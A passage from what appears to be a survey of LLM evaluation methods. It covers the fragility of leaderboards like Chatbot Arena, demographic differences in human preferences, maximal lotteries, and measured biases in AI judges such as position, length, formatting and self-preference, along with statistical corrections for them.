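| Chatbot Arena | AI | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| WebDev Arena | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench | AI | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-Bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

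In both Chatbot Arena votes, a preview version of GPT-4 lost to a much weaker model, once to Vicuna-13B and once to StripedHyena-Nous-7B. One prompt asked how to package Python code and the other asked for C++ project ideas. Without these losses, that version of GPT-4 rises from second place to first, overtaking another preview version. (The paper is inconsistent about which version was which.) When Huang and colleagues showed GPT-5.1 the answers, it rated GPT-4's as clearly better both times. Tamara Broderick, the paper's senior author, suggests in The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* that such voters may have clicked the wrong button or not been paying attention. That is plausible, but they may also have preferred a simpler answer, and it's impossible to tell which from a single vote.

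### Worst-case removal and sampling error

Removing two carefully chosen votes is very different from losing two by chance, because the search picks votes that all push the ranking in the same direction, while random removal takes out both wins and losses. Huang and colleagues also removed 1% of Chatbot Arena's human votes at random, which is nearly 300 times as many votes, and the same model stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. On the other benchmarks, the top model never changed.

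Even so, 77% is low for such a mild test. Removing 1% of votes at random typically changes the gap between two scores by about a tenth of its standard error. The leader changed in 23% of trials, so the gap between the top two must have been less than a tenth of a standard error. They were effectively tied, with confidence intervals that would have overlapped almost completely. The two-vote result therefore mostly shows that first place was not good evidence of a better model.

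Huang and colleagues also tested a ranking based on confidence intervals, in which several models can share first place. Removing 29 of the 57,477 human votes changed which models shared first place. This is stronger evidence of fragility because that ranking already allows for sampling error, although some models will be close to any cut-off.

Worst-case removal shows whether a result depends on a small share of the votes. That matters if those votes could be mistakes, or could come from people unlike those whose opinions the evaluator wants. Sampling error describes how much the result would vary with a new random sample of votes. The usual formulas for sampling error assume that votes are independent, but worst-case removal doesn't need that assumption.

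The percentages in the table are hard to compare, because large benchmarks tend to look more fragile. In a contest of n votes between two models, a lead of z standard errors is a margin of z√n votes. Removing that many of the leader's wins, or z/√n of all votes, produces a tie. A lead of two standard errors depends on 2% of the votes if there are 10,000 but only 0.2% if there are a million, even though the second lead is no more likely to be due to chance.

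For the same reason, the table is weak evidence that expert judges make rankings more robust. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench did better because of its expert labellers and carefully written questions. But its AI-judged version, which used no experts, also needed 1.67% of verdicts removed to change the leader. MT-Bench has only six models and relatively few votes, and the gap between the top two models also matters. When Huang and colleagues removed Chatbot Arena's second-placed model, changing the leader required dropping 38 votes instead of 2.

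### Whether voters can check difficult answers

In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary voters can't reliably check difficult answers, especially under time pressure. They expect voters to pick the answer that is longer or seems more plausible. In their benchmark, GPT-4o wrote both answers in each pair, one correct and one with a subtle error, so style gives few clues. When GPT-4o judged these pairs, it did only slightly better than guessing.

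This shows that the pairs are hard for an AI judge, but not how often people would get them wrong. An evaluator could measure that by giving the same pairs to experts and ordinary voters. Llama 3.3 70B ranked high on MT-Bench but near the bottom on JudgeBench. This gives the argument some indirect support, because it shows that a judge can agree with people fairly well without being good at finding errors.

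Experts also disagree with one another. The 63% agreement rate in MT-Bench came from the votes of 58 human labellers, most of them graduate students. In the previous section's medical example, the judge agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items but with the majority on 51%, so the experts disagreed among themselves on at least 32% of items. An evaluator who used only one of those experts could not have seen this disagreement.

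### HUMAINE

In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) measured how rankings differ between groups of voters. For their evaluation framework, HUMAINE, they recruited 23,404 people in the US and UK through Prolific, the research recruitment company where they work. They sampled 22 groups: three age bands and four ethnic groups in each country, plus three political affiliations in the US and five in the UK. Each group contributed between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons. The groups overlap because one person can count towards an age band, an ethnic group and a political affiliation.

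Participants chose their own topics and chatted with two anonymous models at once, sending both the same messages for at least three turns. They picked the better model, or called a tie, on four criteria and overall. This produced 119,890 judgments of 28 models, or about 24,000 comparisons with five judgments each. An AI model flagged low-effort messages, and the researchers removed anyone with three warnings, less than 1.6% of the sample. The votes weren't checked this way, so someone who chatted attentively and then voted carelessly would be missed.

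The statistical model extends Bradley–Terry to allow for ties and differences between groups. For a voter comparing models i and j,

η = (θi − θj) + (ui − uj) / √3,

where θ is a model's baseline strength and u is the sum of its adjustments for the voter's age, ethnicity and politics. The probabilities are

P(i wins) = e^η / Z, P(tie) = ν / Z, P(j wins) = e^(−η) / Z,

where Z = e^η + e^(−η) + ν, and ν is larger for criteria on which people often call ties. Suppose two models have equal baselines, but i has an adjustment of +0.17 for voters aged 18 to 34 and every other adjustment is zero. Then η is about 0.1. If ν is 0.222, voters in that age band pick i 49.5% of the time and j 40.5%, and call a tie 10% of the time.

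Because the model estimates so many adjustments, some will look large by chance. It therefore shrinks them all towards zero, most strongly where there is little data (a method called partial pooling). Petrova and colleagues then weight each group by its share of the census population to produce the overall ranking.

Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with an estimated 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those 55 and over. In the UK, it fell from second to tenth between the same age groups. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first among older voters in both countries.

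Ties were also more common on some criteria than on others. Only 10% of overall verdicts were ties, compared with 65% of verdicts on trust, ethics and safety. Petrova and colleagues suggest that ordinary conversations rarely test those qualities, or that the models are similar in them. On task performance and reasoning, ties rose from 32% among the youngest voters to 39% among the oldest. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with voters but only 13th on HELM, a collection of automated benchmarks. HELM also used different questions from the voters, so this gap doesn't measure how many errors the voters missed.

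### How much of the shift could be noise

A small group of voters would rank models differently by chance even if it had the same tastes as everyone else. If a group makes 2,000 comparisons among 28 models, each model appears in about 143 of them, and its win rate has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. If the models' true win rates are spread evenly between 30% and 70%, neighbours are 1.5 points apart, and a ranking based on that group's votes would misplace each model by about two places on average.

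That is more than the reported shifts for ethnicity and politics, and not far below the 2.8 for age. The spread of win rates is assumed, and partial pooling reduces the effect of chance by keeping small groups' rankings close to the overall ranking, but noise could still account for a good part of all three shifts.

Noise is less likely to explain why age has the largest average shift. The 22 groups were similar in size, so noise should have moved the ethnic and political rankings about as much as the age rankings. Partial pooling could explain some of the difference if the ethnic and political groups had less data in the final analysis, because it would then have hidden more of their real disagreement. The evidence that age matters is therefore better than the evidence for the exact figure of 2.8. Because the dataset is public, other researchers could check for noise directly by shuffling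 the age labels among participants at random and repeating the analysis. Any average shift that remained would be noise.

Noise is a bigger problem for combinations of traits. A typical combination of age, ethnicity and politics has 105 observations, so each model appears in seven or eight of them. Black supporters of Reform UK, a right-wing party, account for 26 observations across all ages. With a tie rate of about 11%, the standard error for that group is about 6 points. The largest effect of combining ethnicity and politics in the UK was 8.5 points, which could easily be chance in a group that small.

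Participants chose their own topics, so even a real shift in rankings between age groups may reflect different questions rather than different tastes. If one model is better at recipes and another at homework, their ranks could vary with age even if everyone would judge the same answers alike.

### Evidence that demographics explain little

*HUMT DUMT* (Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky, 2025) found no statistically significant demographic differences on a narrower question, whether people like chatbots to sound human. It used several datasets, including PRISM, which has preferences from about 1,500 people in 75 countries. Each answer was scored by using GPT-2, an early language model, to estimate how much more likely the text was after "he said" or "she said" than after "it said". In PRISM, the preferred answers were about 4% less human-like by this measure. Race, gender, age and familiarity with language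 models made no significant difference.

This result is compatible with HUMAINE, because people of all ages could dislike a chatty tone and still disagree about how long or detailed an answer should be. PRISM also has far fewer participants, so Cheng and colleagues could have missed a modest difference between groups. Still, their result is a reason not to assume that a demographic difference in one kind of preference will appear in others.

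*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) found a similarly weak pattern when comparing AI labels with those of human annotators. Some demographic groups agreed with the AI more than others, but these groups differed between datasets. The AI model, the prompt and the difficulty of the task significantly predicted agreement. The paper studied agreement with AI labels, not model rankings, but its findings are another reason to test for demographic effects in each dataset.

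Demographic groups also predict people's preferences only roughly. Two 25-year-olds may want opposite things from a chatbot, and a comparison of age groups would not show their disagreement.

### What one ranking assumes about voters

A standard Bradley–Terry ranking has no term for the voter, so it treats disagreement as random variation around a shared opinion, and each group influences the ranking in proportion to the votes it casts. The order of two models can therefore change when the mix of voters changes, even if nobody's preferences do. Suppose 70% of younger voters prefer model A to model B, but only 35% of older voters do. A wins overall if younger voters cast more than about 43% of the votes, and B wins if they cast fewer.

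HUMAINE weights votes to match census data, rather than accepting whatever mix of people happens to vote. That suits someone who wants to know what the public in the US and UK prefers, but not someone choosing a model for students. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* that a model that beats every other model head to head may still not come first in a Bradley–Terry ranking. Adding a near-copy of one model can also change the order of the others.

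The simplest alternative is a separate ranking for each group. Khalaf and colleagues divided public LMArena votes by prompt language and measured how often two different language groups, drawn in proportion to their share of the votes, preferred opposite models. For the five most disputed pairs of models, the groups disagreed 42% to 47% of the time. For example, Opus 4 Thinking was stronger overall, but non-English groups preferred Gemini 2.0 Flash. These five pairs were the most extreme of many, so chance probably inflates their disagreement rates. Some of the disagreement may also come from differences in a model's quality across languages rather than in voters' taste, since a model can write good English and poor Polish.

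Group rankings also need many more votes. Dividing a fixed number of votes equally among 22 groups makes each confidence interval about 4.7 times as wide. A reader who belongs to several groups must also decide which ranking to use.

### Maximal lotteries

A maximal lottery gives each model a probability instead of a rank. The evaluator first calculates a margin for each pair of models, which is the share of votes for one minus the share for the other. The evaluator then uses these margins to find probabilities such that a model drawn from the lottery wins at least half the time on average against any opponent. If one model beats all the others, it gets 100%. If there are three models and A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A by equal margins, each gets a third. The models with a probability above zero form a top group.

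The result can be very sensitive to the mix of voters. In an example from Khalaf and colleagues, English speakers and Spanish speakers compare three models, which we can again call Ash, Birch and Cedar. Both groups prefer Ash to Birch and Birch to Cedar, but English speakers prefer Ash to Cedar and Spanish speakers prefer Cedar to Ash. Within each group, every preference is 80% to 20%.

If 51% of the voters speak English, Ash narrowly beats Cedar and the lottery gives Ash all the probability. If 49% do, Cedar narrowly beats Ash, which completes a cycle, and the lottery becomes 49.5% Ash, 1% Birch and 49.5% Cedar. Almost half the probability has moved to Cedar, which loses to Birch four times in five. With equal numbers of votes for each pair, a Bradley–Terry ranking would be Ash, Birch, Cedar in both cases.

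Khalaf and colleagues therefore propose robust lotteries, which protect against changes in the mix of voters. The evaluator chooses how far the mix may vary, and the method finds the lottery that does best under the least favorable mix in that range. In the example, if any mix is possible, this lottery picks Ash with probability two-thirds and Birch with probability one-third. It wins at least 40% of the time against any opponent in either group, while Ash alone could win as little as 20% of the time, against Cedar among Spanish speakers.

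On the LMArena votes, the ordinary maximal lottery chose only Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the most protective robust lottery also included DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4. As Khalaf and colleagues increased the protection, win rates on votes held back for testing rose in the worst-served groups and fell modestly in the best-served ones.

A robust lottery still depends on the evaluator's choice of groups, and it protects only against changes in the balance between them. Neither kind of lottery ranks the models outside the top group, so a developer whose model improved from 20th place to 10th would see no change. The guarantees apply to a model drawn at random, or to a service that divides its requests among several models, but not to a person who picks one model from the top group and uses it for everything.

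## Measuring bias in AI judges

Human voters' preferences can belong in a ranking, but an AI judge stands in for human readers or an answer key, so a preference that makes its verdicts differ from theirs is an error. Researchers have mostly studied judges' preferences for answers in certain positions, for certain lengths or formatting, and for text written by the judge itself or a similar model. The basic test is to change one of these features, keep everything else the same, and check whether the verdict changes.

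### Position and the swap test

Position bias is a preference for the answer in a particular slot, whatever its content. The swap test detects it by showing the judge each pair of answers twice, once in each order. An unbiased judge picks the same answer both times, so a judge that picks the first slot both times is choosing by position.

The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the two answers swap places. Net bias is how far the first slot's share of wins is from 50%. A judge can have a high flip rate and no net bias if it picks the first slot in both orders on some pairs and the second slot in both orders on equally many others.

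On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues measured net biases from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. They had predicted a bias of less than 5 points for three judges designed to reason before answering. Gemini 3.1 Pro's bias was within that range at 3.8 points, but GPT-5.4's was 8.3 and DeepSeek V3.2's was 9.4. The judges ran with reasoning switched off, so these figures may not apply to their normal settings.

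Some of the figures may also be too high. Without ties, net bias can be at most half the flip rate, so Qwen 3 8B's flip rate of 19% allows a bias of at most 9.5 points, but the reported figure is 19.2. The way ties are counted could explain the difference. If a tie counts as "not a win for the first answer", a judge that has no position preference and calls 10% of pairs ties will appear to have a bias of 5 points.

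Even the direction of a judge's position bias depends on the set-up. In Yagubyan's experiment, GPT-4o-mini mostly chose the first answer on 21 of 29 tasks. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested the same model on SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human ratings. The model chose the same slot in both orders on 300 pairs, and on 273 of them it chose the second slot. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second slot on 794 of 795 such pairs, though Norman and colleagues had found a bias of only 4.1 points for it on MT-Bench. An evaluator therefore has to run the swap test with the same prompt and kind of answers that will be used for the ranking.

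Tests of position bias should also use answers that differ but are close enough in quality for their order to affect the verdict. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) found almost no position bias in five judges, but the two answers in each test pair were identical, so a tie was the obvious verdict. By contrast, *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini chose the same position in both orders on 78.7% of pairs in one set of long answers.

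Position bias changes a ranking when some candidates appear in the favoured slot more often than others. In the experiment covered in the next section, the position effect was 8.6 points, larger than the gap between many neighbouring models.

### What averaging both orders removes

The usual remedy for position bias is to judge every pair in both orders and average the results. Suppose model Ash should beat model Birch 60% of the time, but the judge's bias adds 10 percentage points to the win rate of whichever answer comes first. Ash then wins 70% of the time when its answer comes first and 50% when it comes second, which averages to the correct 60%.

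Averaging over both orders cancels position bias less exactly if the bias is a constant on the log-odds scale that the Bradley–Terry model uses. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) estimated a shift of 1.42 towards the first slot for Claude Sonnet 4.6, enough to make it pick the first of two equally good answers about 80% of the time. With that shift, a model that should win 64% of its comparisons would average 59% over both orders, and its 100-point lead on the Elo-like scale would shrink to 64 points. The ranking of the models stays the same. Adding a position term to the Bradley–Terry model removes the shift properly, because the effect of position can be estimated when each pair appears in both orders.

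Averaging a model's win rate over both answer orders doesn't remove position bias when the benefit of a position depends on the model. Suppose Ash and Birch are equally good, but coming first raises Ash's win rate by 20 percentage points, because its answers start with a strong summary, and raises Birch's by only 4. Ash then wins 70% of the time when it comes first and 46% when it comes second, for an average of 58%. The swap test can't distinguish this from a case where Ash should win 58% of the time and the judge adds 12 points to whichever answer comes first, because both cases produce the same two win rates.

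Position bias appears to vary between pairs of answers. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a different study from Soumik's with the same main title, collected over 150,000 judgments from 15 judges and found that the bias depended strongly on the gap in quality between the two answers and only weakly on length. A single correction for every pair will therefore be too large for some and too small for others. The finding doesn't establish that particular models benefit, since a bias that grows when answers are close in quality could still affect both models equally.

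Some evaluators record a tie when a judge's verdict changes after the two answers are swapped. This works badly if the reference labels contain no ties. On LLMBar, where one answer in each pair is always better, the rule lowered the accuracy of the judges in Soumik's study by 4 to 13 points because every tie counted as a mistake.

### BabelJudge

Order effects can also vary with language. In *BabelJudge*, KC (2026) took ten good answers in each of four languages and damaged them in five ways, such as dropping sentences, changing numbers or repeating text. The undamaged answer should always beat the damaged one, so the test needs no human labels. The judge was a compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B, small enough to run on a laptop. Order consistency is the share of pairs on which the judge gave the same verdict whichever answer came first.

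| Language | Accuracy | Order consistency | Preferred the padded answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 81.5% | 0.63 | 7.5% |
| Hindi | 83.5% | 0.67 | 25% |
| Arabic | 77% | 0.64 | 17.5% |
| Swahili | 66% | 0.48 | 17.5% |

In Swahili, the judge picked the better answer in 66% of the verdicts that weren't ties, although KC compares the result to flipping a coin. Its net position bias was small, so most of the inconsistency did not come from favouring one slot. Averaging both orders would make the Swahili results less noisy, but the judge would still miss many errors. Each language has only ten source answers, so differences of a few points mean little. In the padding column, which has 40 judgments per language, English and Hindi differ by only seven.

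### Length and formatting

Length bias is a preference for longer answers that their quality doesn't justify. To isolate it, Soumik had 50 answers expanded to about 2.8 times their length without improving them. The score is the share of verdicts for the longer version minus the share for the shorter one. It was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. When the shorter version was missing content, all five judges preferred the complete one at least 88% of the time.

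Norman and colleagues tested the same five judges, among others, and found almost no length bias in any of them. Across ordinary MT-Bench answers, the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length was below 0.011 for every judge. The two tests measure different things, because ordinary answers differ in content as well as length, and the differences in content could offset a preference for padding. Soumik's test removes most of those differences, but artificial padding may be rare in real answers.

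The kind of extra text also affects a judge's verdict. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini always preferred an answer with authoritative-sounding but empty elaboration, yet marked down obvious filler. A word count would not distinguish between the two.

Formatting had a larger effect than length in most of the judges Soumik tested. When two answers had the same content but one used markdown (headings, bold text and lists) and the other used plain prose, the preference for markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and +0.10 for GPT-4o. Without ties, +0.68 means the markdown answers win 84% of comparisons, which would put a model that used markdown 288 points ahead on the Elo-like scale. Real models also differ in content, so the effect on a leaderboard would normally be smaller.

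Markdown can make an answer easier to read, so some preference for it might be legitimate. To check this, Soumik had two people judge 30 of the pairs. They preferred markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the five AI judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. The sample is small, but readability alone doesn't easily explain a gap that large.

### Why comparisons can't separate length from quality

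Regression adjustment adds a length term to the Bradley–Terry model, as LMSYS did for Chatbot Arena. But a longer answer may win either because the judge favors length or because the answer is better.

Xu and colleagues show that when every answer has its own quality score, comparisons alone cannot separate the two. Let θ be an answer's quality, x its length and c the judge's taste for length. Ignoring position, the log-odds that answer a beats answer b are

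θa − θb + c(xa − xb).

For any number δ, adding δx to each answer's quality θ and subtracting δ from the judge's bias c leaves every probability unchanged. For example, if a long answer (x = 1) beats a short one (x = 0) in 73% of comparisons, the log-odds are about 1. The long answer could be better by 1 with an unbiased judge, the two could be equally good with a bias toward length of 1, or the long answer could be worse by 1 with a bias of 2. All three explanations fit the verdicts equally well, and more comparisons wouldn't change that. Xu and colleagues confirmed this on 48 sets of real verdicts, where collecting 26 times as many comparisons added no information about c.

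A Bayesian model will still produce an estimate because it starts with a prior, an assumption about which values are likely. Here the prior treats quality and length as unrelated, so the model attributes most of any link between length and winning to the judge's bias. If longer answers really are better, the adjustment penalises them.

Chatbot Arena's length adjustment can estimate the effect of length on votes separately from model strength, because it gives each model a single strength score and the same model's answers vary in length. But the estimated effect includes any real benefit of longer answers, so the adjustment can underrate a model that writes more because it covers more of the question.

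### When length correction helps and when it hurts

Xu and colleagues first tested the correction on answers whose length and quality were unrelated by design. They built sets of 30 answers from true and false statements and added empty elaboration to some. Fifteen judges compared the answers, and the task was to find the five that contained only true statements. Recall is the share of those five that ranked in the top five.

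| Judge | Estimated taste for elaboration | Recall without correction | Recall with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +1.78 | 50% | 82% |
| GPT-4o-mini | +0.98 | 56% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.46 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +0.05 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.50 | 93% | 87% |

The correction helped the judges that scored elaborate answers higher but could still recognise true statements. The strongest judges had nothing for it to improve, and it slightly hurt Claude Haiku 4.5, which scored brief answers higher. Swapping the order of the answers didn't reduce length bias, because an answer is the same length in either position. A simpler method, fitting the scores first and then removing their trend with length, worked as well as the full model.

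On existing datasets, the results depended on whether length was a sign of quality.

| Dataset | Reference | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, Neighbor subset | Human labels | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| LLMBar, Natural subset | Human labels | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| SummEval | Human scores | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Nectar | GPT-4 rankings | 0.58 | 0.52 |

The LLMBar figures measure agreement with the labels, and the others measure recall of the best answers. LLMBar's Neighbor subset contains worse answers that look attractive. GPT-4o-mini preferred the longer answer in 40% of the subset's pairs, but the longer answer was correct in only 13%. In SummEval, longer summaries tended to have higher human scores, so correcting for length removed real information.

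The comparison is imperfect. Xu and colleagues used the human labels to fit the LLMBar correction, which an evaluator without labels couldn't do. Nectar's reference rankings come from GPT-4, which has its own bias toward detail, so the drop there may partly reflect that the corrected judge no longer shared that bias. In simulations, the correction started to do harm once the correlation between length and quality passed a threshold between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the set-up.

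Xu and colleagues propose two ways to check whether a judge's preference for longer answers is a bias. An evaluator can write a short and a long version of every answer with the same content, and assign both the same quality score. Comparing the two versions then directly measures how much the judge favors length, at least for that kind of added text. The evaluator can also collect a few trusted verdicts and apply a length correction only if the corrected scores agree with them at least as well as the uncorrected scores do. With ten or more trusted verdicts, this rule never applied the correction where length was a legitimate sign of quality, though the sample was too small to rule out an error rate of up to 6%. Even with 40 trusted verdicts, it applied the correction in only 59% of cases where length was misleading.

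### Why a high self-score proves little

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own answers higher than they deserve. If a judge gives its own answers a 70% win rate, it may be biased, or its answers may have been better 70% of the time. To tell which, the evaluator needs another measure of the answers' quality.

One way to measure bias is to have outside judges assess the same answers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) uses three other AI models for this, though their own mistakes then affect the result. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares each judge's ranking of its own medical answer with outside judges' rankings of that answer. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the outside judges did, and the effect remained after allowing for the answer's position and the judge's generosity.

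Judges may also choose their own wrong answers because the question is hard. A model that gets a fact wrong will probably accept the same error in another model's answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore measures how much more often a judge favours its own wrong answer than a wrong answer to the same question from a similarly capable model. If it favours both equally often, it lacks the relevant knowledge but shows no self-preference by this definition.

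Judges' preference for their own work can disappear under better controls. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models judge selections instead of written answers, so that writing style could not influence the scores. Judges showed no self-preference when they didn't know who had made a selection, and a small effect in the opposite direction remained after controlling for quality and strictness. But they gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another's, even when the labels were false.

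In the medical study, hiding the models' names made little difference, and revealing them reduced self-preference by about 8%. Style could explain both results. A judge can respond to familiar phrasing in a medical answer without knowing who wrote it, but a selection contains no phrasing. This is only a possibility, since the studies also differ in other ways. Either way, removing names is easy but unlikely to be enough when judges read ordinary text.

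### CyclicJudge

*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) had five models answer the same prompts and judge all the answers, including their own. These are the average marks out of ten on MT-Bench.

| Candidate | Qwen as judge | Llama as judge | GPT as judge | Gemini as judge | Claude as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.02 | 8.98 | 8.20 | 9.88 | 8.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.91 | 8.81 | 8.67 | 9.71 | 8.49 |
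| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.96 | 9.06 | 7.91 | 9.62 | 8.52 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.87 | 8.71 | 6.90 | 8.58 | 7.26 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.02 | 8.39 | 6.09 | 7.16 | 5.99 |

Zhu and colleagues estimate a judge's bias towards a candidate as the average mark the judge gives that candidate minus the average given by all five judges. Qwen gave itself about 0.9 more than the panel did. It tied for first under its own marks but came last under those of the other four judges. Qwen's high self-score could partly reflect an inability to tell the candidates apart, since all the marks it gave lie between 7.87 and 8.02.

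Self-preference can also affect which model ranks first. The three judges other than Gemini and GPT all put Gemini ahead of GPT, by 0.16 on average. GPT put itself ahead by 0.47, and Gemini put itself ahead by 0.17. Averaged over all five judges, Gemini's lead shrinks to 0.03.

On MindEval, a benchmark of mental health conversations scored from 1 to 5, Claude scored itself 0.41 points above the panel average and scored every other candidate below the panel average. This didn't change which model came first, because three of the other four judges also ranked Claude first. A judge's strictness also depended on the benchmark. Gemini was the most lenient on MT-Bench but one of the harshest on MindEval.

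CyclicJudge rotates the judges. With five judges, the first marks one answer, the second marks the next, and so on in a cycle. Every model gets the same mix of strict and lenient judges, but each answer needs only one judgment. On MT-Bench, with five judgments per question, a single judge chosen at random produced a different top model from the full panel in 51% of trials. Picking a judge at random each time reduced this to 33%, and rotation reduced it to 20%. The top two models were only 0.03 apart, so a small error could change the winner.

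Rotation cancels differences between the judges' average marks, but it doesn't remove self-preference or a bias that the whole panel shares. Qwen's inflated mark for itself raises its panel average from 6.91 to 7.13, and it counts for the same share of Qwen's score under rotation, one fifth. An evaluator could leave out self-judgments but would then need to adjust for strictness, because Gemini would lose the most lenient judge, itself, while GPT would keep it.

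### Judges that share a candidate's mistakes

Excluding a model from judging itself may not be enough, because other candidates can share its gaps in knowledge. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured this with 9 judges and 39 candidates on 8,707 difficult questions. The candidates answered each question once as multiple choice and once in their own words. The judges marked the written answers right or wrong without seeing the solution, and the multiple-choice answers gave an independent measure of accuracy.

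Goel and colleagues also used the multiple-choice answers to measure similarity. Their statistic, CAPA, works like Cohen's kappa but calculates chance agreement from the two models' accuracies. Suppose two models are each right 60% of the time on questions with four options. If their mistakes are unrelated, they choose the same option on about 41% of questions, including 5% where they make the same mistake. If they actually agree on 70%, CAPA is (0.70 − 0.41) / (1 − 0.41), or about 0.49. The full version uses the probability each model assigns to every option, not just its final choice.

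Judges gave higher scores to candidates that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Some of this is expected, because accurate models give many of the same correct answers. After controlling for the candidates' accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 for every judge. The control is imperfect because multiple-choice accuracy only approximates the quality of written answers.

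This kind of bias can reverse a ranking. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On the multiple-choice version, Llama-3.1-70B was right 51% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B only 41%. Shared errors can explain this without favouritism, because a judge that makes the same mistake as a candidate will accept the wrong answer as correct. Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, so the members of a judge panel can all be wrong together.

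### Estimating several biases at once

Separate tests can confuse one bias with another. A judge may seem to favour its own answers when it actually favours long ones and happens to write at length. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, propose fitting a single regression to all the scores. In simplified form, the score that judge j gives candidate i depends on

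overall level + strictness of j + quality of i + extra preference of j for i + (taste of j for length) × (length).

The extra preference shows whether a judge rates a particular candidate higher or lower than the judge's general strictness and the candidate's general quality would predict. Each judge has its own length term. For marks from 1 to 10, the model places the sum of its terms on a continuous scale and estimates the cut-offs between marks, so the step from 5 to 6 needn't equal the step from 9 to 10. For pairwise comparisons, the model predicts the probability that one candidate wins, and the length term uses the difference in length between the two answers.

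The method is Bayesian, so each estimate comes with a credible interval, a range that contains the true value with a stated probability if the statistical model is right. In one example, two AI judges each seemed to favour the model from their own family, but the intervals overlapped and Dubois and colleagues recommended collecting more data. In another, agreement between a person and the AI judges was worse than chance. Removing each judge's average strictness raised agreement substantially, which showed that the judges mostly disagreed about how strict to be.

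All the examples use simulated data, so they show what the method can detect but not how biased real judges are. The regression also can't determine which judge is right without an independent measure of quality. Suppose judge A gives model A an 8 and model B a 7, while judge B gives both a 7. Judge A may be overrating its own model, or judge B may be underrating model A, its competitor. Human marks could help determine which. The length term needs the same care as the length adjustments described above, because longer answers may deserve higher marks.

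### Which biases have shrunk

Position bias has shrunk on easier comparisons. Norman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which swapping the order of the answers changed 25% to 50% of verdicts. In their own tests, the median rate was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on the harder JudgeBench. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 13% on MT-Bench to 38% on JudgeBench, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed fewer verdicts on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench. But strong judges can still favor one position when the answers are close in quality. Xu and colleagues' estimate for Claude Opus 4.8, based on a single set of answers, implies that it would choose the first of two equally good answers about 80% of the time.

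The decline in length bias is clearer. In Xu and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 showed far less bias toward empty elaboration than cheaper judges did. Evaluators often choose cheaper models for large jobs, so they still need to test for length bias. There is no comparable evidence that the preference for markdown has fallen. It was the largest bias in most of the judges Soumik tested, which date from 2024 and 2025.

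Some newer judges still favor their own outputs. Zhu and colleagues found this self-preference in GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, among others. Its size depends heavily on the task and the controls. Judges' preference for models that make similar mistakes may be harder to remove, because a judge cannot reliably reject an error it would make itself.

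## Separating judge variance from model differences

In the CyclicJudge experiment, Gemini was more lenient than GPT with every candidate, and Qwen favoured itself. Favouring one candidate can change the ranking, while being equally lenient with all of them does not. Evaluators can measure how much each effect contributes to the variation in scores using generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, where several people often mark the same exam.

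### The parts of a mark

The method treats each mark as a sum:

mark = overall average + model + item + judge + (model × item) + (model × judge) + (item × judge) + (model × item × judge) + noise

The model term is how far a candidate's marks are above or below average across all items and judges. The item term measures how easy an item is, and the judge term measures how lenient a judge is. The terms with a × are interactions. A candidate that is better at maths than at poetry has a model × item effect, and a judge that favours one candidate more than the other judges do produces a model × judge effect. Noise is the variation in marks when the same judge marks the same answer again.

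The evaluator estimates the variance (σ²) of each term, which is its average squared size. This works best when every judge marks every candidate's answer to every item more than once. If each judge marks each answer only once, the evaluator can't separate noise from the three-way interaction between judge, candidate and item.

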